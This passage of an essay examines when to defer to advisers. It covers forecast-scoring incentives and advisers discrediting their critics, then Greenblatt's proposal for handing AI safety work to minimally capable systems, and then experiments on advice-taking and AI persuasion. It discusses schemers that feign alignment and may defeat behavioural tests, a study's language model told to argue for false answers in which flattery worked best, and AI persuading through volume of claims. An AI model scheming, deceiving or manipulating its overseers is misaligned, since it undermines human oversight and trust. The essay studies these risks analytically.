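An adviser that cares only about its Brier score will predict that the ferry will close, even if it doesn't want that to happen. When a forecast of q is correct, its expected Brier score is q(1 − q), where lower is better. That is 0.21 for the forecast of 0.7 and about 0.05 for the forecast of 0.05, because near-certain failure is easier to predict than likely success. Rewarding advisers for accuracy can therefore give them a reason to prefer a predictable bad outcome to a less predictable good one.

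One precaution is to have the adviser seal some of its forecasts until after the event. This shows whether it can predict outcomes its announcements don't affect, but a sealed forecast can't help anyone decide what to do. The town council could instead ask what would happen under each of its options, such as with and without a subsidy, and then choose for itself. The adviser would then have to say that the ferry could do well.

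But the council can check only the forecast for the option it takes. If an adviser that opposes the subsidy says the ferry would fail even with it, and the council believes this, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. The council could keep the adviser honest by occasionally choosing at random. If it tries the option the adviser opposes 5% of the time, and makes the penalty for a wrong forecast twenty times as large on those occasions, the average penalty for a false forecast is the same as if the council always checked. A town can take this risk with ferry subsidies, but nobody should try an option that might be catastrophic just to test the adviser's forecast.

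### Control over the other sources

A deferrer can also ask other people what they think of the adviser, but the adviser may have influenced them first. It may pay the experts who would review its work, or recommend which experts to ask. If all the reviewers rely on data the adviser supplied, they may repeat its errors in good faith. The adviser can also influence how the deferrer will react to critics, even if it can't influence the critics themselves.

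Nguyen distinguishes echo chambers from *epistemic bubbles*. People in a bubble don't hear from the other side, and may change their minds if they do. People in an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders, so hearing from them doesn't help. If a leader has warned followers that outsiders will attack him, an attack can strengthen their trust in him because it makes his warning look correct.

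Suppose a deferrer is 70% confident that its adviser is honest, and a critic then accuses the adviser of lying. What the deferrer should conclude depends on the circumstances in which it thinks the critic would make such an accusation.

| The deferrer's view of the critic | Chance of accusing an honest adviser | Chance of accusing a dishonest one | Credence in the adviser's honesty after the accusation |
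|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and well informed | 10% | 90% | 0.21 |
| Attacks everyone | 90% | 90% | 0.70 |
| Mainly attacks honest advisers | 90% | 45% | 0.82 |

The deferrer applies Bayes' rule correctly in every row. If it has accepted the adviser's claim that the critics target honest people, a second independent accusation raises its credence in the adviser's honesty to 0.90. An adviser that has planted this belief in advance therefore no longer needs to answer its critics.

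The deferrer can protect itself by treating an adviser's warning against critics as evidence about the adviser. A dishonest adviser has more to fear from critics, so it has more reason to discredit them. If dishonest advisers give such warnings 80% of the time and honest ones 20% of the time, hearing one should lower the deferrer's confidence that the adviser is honest from 0.7 to 0.37. But honest advisers may give warnings just as often as dishonest ones. If good doctors tell patients to ignore quacks as often as dishonest doctors disparage their rivals, the warning is not evidence of whether a doctor is honest.

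It seems safer to set up the checks before the adviser has any influence. The deferrer can choose the reviewers, make sure the adviser doesn't pay them, and decide what findings would make it stop trusting the adviser. This is much harder for someone who already relies on the adviser. Nguyen suggests that people in an echo chamber need a kind of reboot, in which they set aside what they have learned about whom to trust and start again by trusting everyone equally. That might work, but people who think outsiders are malicious have little reason to try it.

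### Deferring to the least capable system that can do the job

All these forms of manipulation tend to become easier as the adviser's advantage grows, so it makes sense to prefer an adviser that is only just capable enough. Ryan Greenblatt makes a related argument about AI in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). He considers letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their own successors, managing other dangers and deciding on strategy. He thinks this would be very risky and would much rather developers had more time, but he accepts that those who are short of time may have no better option.

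Greenblatt recommends handing over to systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate research, practical work and strategy on AI safety. He expects these systems to be about as able as top human experts, but far faster. One of his reasons is that he thinks more capable systems are more likely to be *schemers*, systems that pretend to be on their developers' side while working against them. People can also oversee a less capable system more easily, and are more likely to keep control of it until the handover.

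Greenblatt argues that greater speed is a weak reason to wait for a more capable system. Even the first suitable systems might work 20 times as fast as people, and people would need at least a few months to prepare a safe handover, so going from 20 times to 500 times would save little time. The first systems could also decide later whether to hand over to more capable ones, and could spend much longer on that question than people could.

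The argument depends on several conditions:

- The systems are not schemers, and nothing else makes tests of their behaviour badly misleading. They might, for example, behave differently because they recognise a test. Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers deal with these problems separately.
- They have good judgement and really try to help, even on questions where nobody can check the answer.
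- They accept correction and shutdown by the people officially in charge.
- They remain reliable through an amount of work that would take people decades.

Greenblatt hopes that the systems don't have to be perfect at the start, because good enough ones would make their successors better. He calls the range of good enough starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but not that it is easy to reach. He tentatively puts the chance of managing the risks above 90%, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over other dangers.

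That figure is conditional on a good start, which excludes scheming, so it leaves out much of the problem of the patient deceiver. Greenblatt says high confidence is hard to achieve mostly because it requires ruling out scheming. He suggests giving systems staged opportunities to misbehave, but doubts that such tests would work reliably against a system trying to defeat them. Lower capability probably makes the problem smaller, but it doesn't give developers a way to tell whether they have solved it.

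Limiting capability is also a weaker safeguard against persuasion than it might seem. In the earlier example, being convinced was nearly worthless as evidence because the persuader chose the best of twenty arguments. If the persuader could try only five, the listener's probability would be 0.67 instead of 0.53. But Greenblatt imagines thousands of AI copies or more, each perhaps 50 times as fast as a person. Even if none were cleverer than a human expert, together they could try far more arguments than any human could.

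The minimum capability needed for the work may be dangerously high. If the work requires systems that learn from limited data as efficiently as the best human experts, those systems might quickly far surpass the experts by training on much more data than a person ever sees. Greenblatt guesses the work doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident, and he says the possibility makes his proposal look considerably worse.

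Greenblatt also discusses the objection that AI safety experts disagree so strongly that even expert-level judgement may not be good enough. He thinks it probably is, because evidence could settle many of the disagreements and the systems could combine several approaches. A commenter replied that the experts each act on their own approach instead of combining several, and asked whether systems modelled on them would have the same bias. Greenblatt said he had already allowed for such biases, but accepted that companies might want to use their own approach.

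A system with good judgement might conclude that the company that developed it has been reckless, and say so. The company would have a reason to train it not to reach or express such conclusions, which could damage the judgement that made it worth deferring to. The company's leaders might also ignore its advice to slow down.

After the handover, people would keep some way of seeing how things were going, but the systems would also have to monitor the arrangement and bring people back in if it was going badly. Reliable systems might do this better than people could, but they would then be largely responsible for checking themselves. Greenblatt also suggests seeing whether the systems can make a compelling case that deferring to them is safe, and discounting that case because they might be malign. The discount may have to be very large, because skilled persuaders could argue almost as convincingly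 for an unsafe handover.

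## What experiments show about how people defer

In the examples so far, the deferrers mostly calculate correctly and go wrong only when they start from a false belief about the adviser. Real people may also hold a correct belief about the adviser but use it badly. Psychologists usually test this with questions that have a right answer, so they can compare what people did with what would have worked best.

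### How far people move towards advice

In a typical experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is the fraction of the way that the participant moves towards the adviser:

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{adviser's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Someone who guesses 40, hears 60 and settles on 46 gives the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it outright.

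The best weight to give the adviser's estimate depends on how accurate the adviser is relative to the participant. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is the participant's average squared error divided by the sum of both average squared errors. That is 0.5 if they are equally accurate, and 0.8 if the adviser's average squared error is a quarter of the participant's.

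People usually give advice less weight than this. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good.

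This *egocentric discounting* does little harm if the adviser is no better than the participant. If the participant's own average squared error is 1, a weight of 0.37 on the adviser's opinion reduces it to 0.53, and the best weight would reduce it to 0.50. With the more accurate adviser, a weight of 0.48 reduces the error to 0.33, but copying the adviser would reduce it to 0.25, and the best weight would reduce it to 0.20. People with a much better adviser may therefore do better to replace their opinion with the adviser's, as the preemption view recommends, than to combine the two in their usual way.

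People may discount advice because they stay too close to their first answer, or because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes both explanations and notes that they are compatible. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to confidence in one's first answer combined with little trust in the advice. Some of the caution may also come from how the experiments are designed. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* points out that most of them show people someone else's opinion that was never offered as advice.

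People can underweight advice even when they have the chance to learn how good the adviser is. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 participants judge which way dots were moving on a screen, with help from seven artificial advisers in turn. In the first of two experiments, participants saw the right answer after every trial, so they could learn how accurate each adviser was. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants on average, but participants gave their advice a weight of only 0.36.

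Advice still raised their accuracy from 42% to 51%. Participants missed the largest gains when they had the best advisers. When an adviser was right 20 percentage points more often than they were, their final answers were 6 points less accurate than the adviser's. A statistical model with the same information would have scored 12 points above the participants, or about 6 points above the adviser. The best policy was to combine the two opinions, but participants did this so badly that they would have done better by copying the adviser.

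In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's, but the same errors persisted. Participants also gave too much weight to advisers who expressed more confidence, even when those advisers were no more accurate. The one adviser less accurate than the participants did not lower their accuracy, because they were cautious about taking advice. The advisers had no interests of their own, so the experiment leaves out most of the reasons for distrust that matter outside the laboratory.

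### From distrust of algorithms to reliance on AI

Early studies of computer advisers had opposite findings. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) traces *algorithm aversion*, trusting computers less than is rational, to work by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, and *algorithm appreciation*, trusting computers too much, to work by Logg and colleagues in 2019. Both findings may be right, since the circumstances differed.

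In a forecasting experiment, people gave advice from a personal AI about as much weight as advice from a human expert. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports average weights of 0.41 for the AI and 0.44 for the expert. A different way of calculating the weight gives 0.55 for the same AI, so a small difference between studies may mean little.

An average weight also doesn't show whether people follow the right advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore calculates separately how often people accept correct and incorrect advice when they and an AI system disagree at first. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) similarly counts how often people keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong.

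People can get better at choosing when to follow advice, as measured by their share of right choices, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose advice is right 75% of the time. Someone who follows 60% of it at random makes the right choice, to follow or reject, in 55% of cases. Following 80% at random raises that to 65%, and following all of it raises it to 75%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an example with advice of this accuracy. Adding explanations and separate recommendations for each type of data raised the share of right choices from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because people followed the advice more often. They did not get better at telling when it was wrong.

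### What people learn from an adviser's record

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions with two options each, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

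| Participant's view of the last question | Feedback | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (123 people) | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (128 people) | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct (106 people) | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct (97 people) | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |

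With feedback, people learned from the adviser's record, but not as much as they should have. Suppose someone first thinks an adviser's accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. After it gets four out of four answers wrong, they should expect it to be right only one time in six. When there are two options, its advice is then evidence for the other one. Yet 61% of the unsure participants ended up agreeing with it. Some would have changed their answers anyway, since Jones and colleagues estimated that people this unsure switch by chance about 40% of the time.

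Without feedback, the adviser's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. Nobody had shown these participants the record, but they had some evidence of how reliable the adviser was. In the first four conversations of the experiment with confident participants, when the adviser argued against their view, those without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers and 48% of the false ones. They resisted some of the bad advice but didn't trust the adviser any less afterwards.

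Earlier experiments found that people could sometimes recognise a bad adviser without feedback. In one, advisers estimated the dates of historical events, and a wildly wrong date could expose an adviser's ignorance. A bad adviser is harder to recognise when it is a language model arguing for one of two options, and Jones and colleagues suggest that the model's fluent explanations may hide its mistakes.

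Participants were also poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those whose adviser had always misled them rated honest error at 5.7 out of 7 and deliberate deception at 5.9 as explanations. Whether an adviser is mistaken or lying affects what to do next, because a lying adviser may know the right answer and may also choose when to be honest.

In a fourth experiment, some of the advisers were people. The language model persuaded participants in 83% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 65%. In the last conversation, the model persuaded 90% of participants if it had a perfect record and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. The participants in the first three experiments were all psychology students, and four conversations are a short history compared with months of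 using the same assistant.

### Expecting an AI to choose as a person would

An adviser's accuracy matters less when the right choice depends on the deferrer's own preferences. In a laboratory experiment in January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*) tested whether people know what an AI system would choose for them. They asked 300 people in the United States to make nine economic decisions, then predict the average choice that the language model GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. Participants earned a bonus for each accurate prediction.

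| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | The AI's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days worth waiting for, instead of 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |

In every decision, the average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. He and colleagues call this *anthropomorphic projection*. On their scale from 0 (matching the average human choice) to 1 (matching the AI's), predictions scored between 0.08 and 0.20. The score ignores direction, so it overstates how well people predicted the AI's choice on the bet. They expected the AI to be slightly bolder than they were, but it was much more cautious.

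People also expected the AI to share their tastes, which He and colleagues call *self-projection*. Someone who gave the stranger 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more, although the AI's choice did not depend on who was predicting. This may be partly reasonable, since a person's own choice is evidence of what people generally choose, and the AI might resemble people. But experience with AI tools did not make the predictions more accurate. In a second experiment, people projected their tastes about as much when they predicted each other's choices.

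He and colleagues use a simple model to show how these mistakes could affect delegation. The best action for a person is ω + θ, where ω depends on the details of the problem and θ is the person's taste. The AI knows ω and chooses ω + b, where b is its bias. The person loses the squared distance between the action taken and the best one. Acting without knowing ω loses σ² on average, where σ² is the variance of ω, and finding out exactly what it is costs c. The person notices only a fraction r of the AI's bias, and believes that the AI shares a fraction ρ of their taste. If the bias averages zero over all problems, they delegate when

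$$r^2\,\mathbb{E}[b^2] + (1-\rho)^2\theta^2 < \min\{\sigma^2, c\}.$$

The true average loss from delegating is 𝔼[b²] + θ². Suppose 𝔼[b²] is 2, θ and σ² are both 1, and c, the cost of looking into the problem, is 0.5. With r at 0.15 and ρ at 0.4, which are typical of the experiment, the person expects to lose about 0.41 by delegating, and delegates. The true average loss is 3, six times c.

Improving the AI can even make such a person worse off. Suppose their taste is average (θ = 0), σ² is 1, r is 0.2 and the AI always overshoots by 5.1. They expect to lose 1.04 by delegating, so they never do. If a better version overshoots by 4.9, they expect to lose only 0.96, so they delegate whenever finding out ω would mean a larger loss than that, and they actually lose 24.

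The participants predicted the AI's choices but never had to decide whether to delegate to it, so this over-delegation follows from the model and was not observed in the experiment. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may make choices closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think self-projection is more likely to last, because people with different tastes will probably keep making different predictions about the same AI.

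### How persuasive AI systems are

Advisers can also try to change what a deferrer wants or supports. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders across four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. An earlier version, from June 2026, was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved participants' ratings, compared with a chat about another topic, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

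| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

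The AI's lead seems to come from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across both human and AI persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people changed their views.

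Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring messages to the listener makes them more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, but also large experiments in which personalisation had only small effects.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The AI's effect on political attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable in that group.

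All the participants were paid volunteers talking by text to a stranger. A friend or family doctor might do better against an AI than these persuaders did, and repeated conversations might have longer-lasting effects than a single one.

### Changed minds, accuracy and manipulation

A person who changes their mind may become more or less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues measured support for policies and gifts to charity, which have no correct answer to check against, so their results don't show that AI made anyone's judgement worse.

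The questions in the experiments by Jones and colleagues do have correct answers, and accuracy did not always change in the same direction. In the first experiment, the adviser persuaded 79% of participants in the last conversation, but their accuracy hardly changed, from 51% to 47%, because the adviser was right about half the time. In the third, every participant began the last conversation with the right answer and the adviser always argued for the wrong one, so accuracy could only fall, and it dropped to 71%. In the fourth, 60% changed their answers and accuracy rose from 50% to 61%.

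*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) provides clearer evidence of harm by comparing people with and without AI advice. In one experiment with 863 participants, access to advice that could be wrong lowered the share of correct answers by about 17 percentage points, or 11 when more was at stake. It also made people much less willing to admit they didn't know. The size of the loss depends on how bad the advice is, so these figures don't measure the effect of AI advice in general.

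Persuaders can be more persuasive without being less accurate. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some AI models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, and others made far less accurate ones. But true and false claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. A persuader that produces as many claims as possible therefore loses little persuasiveness when some of them are false.

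On most definitions, whether influence is manipulative depends on how it works, so a change of mind or a loss of accuracy is not enough to show manipulation. An adviser may manipulate someone by flattering them into a true belief, or mislead them through an honest mistake without manipulating them. Jones and colleagues told their language model to argue for false answers as persuasively as it could, which would count as trickery on most accounts. They also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

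The political conversations are harder to classify, because Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a given listener. In both cases people would be responding to reasons, although some of those reasons may be false. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without assessing them. An AI that can produce arguments for either side could then exploit that habit, like the persuader who picks the best of twenty arguments.
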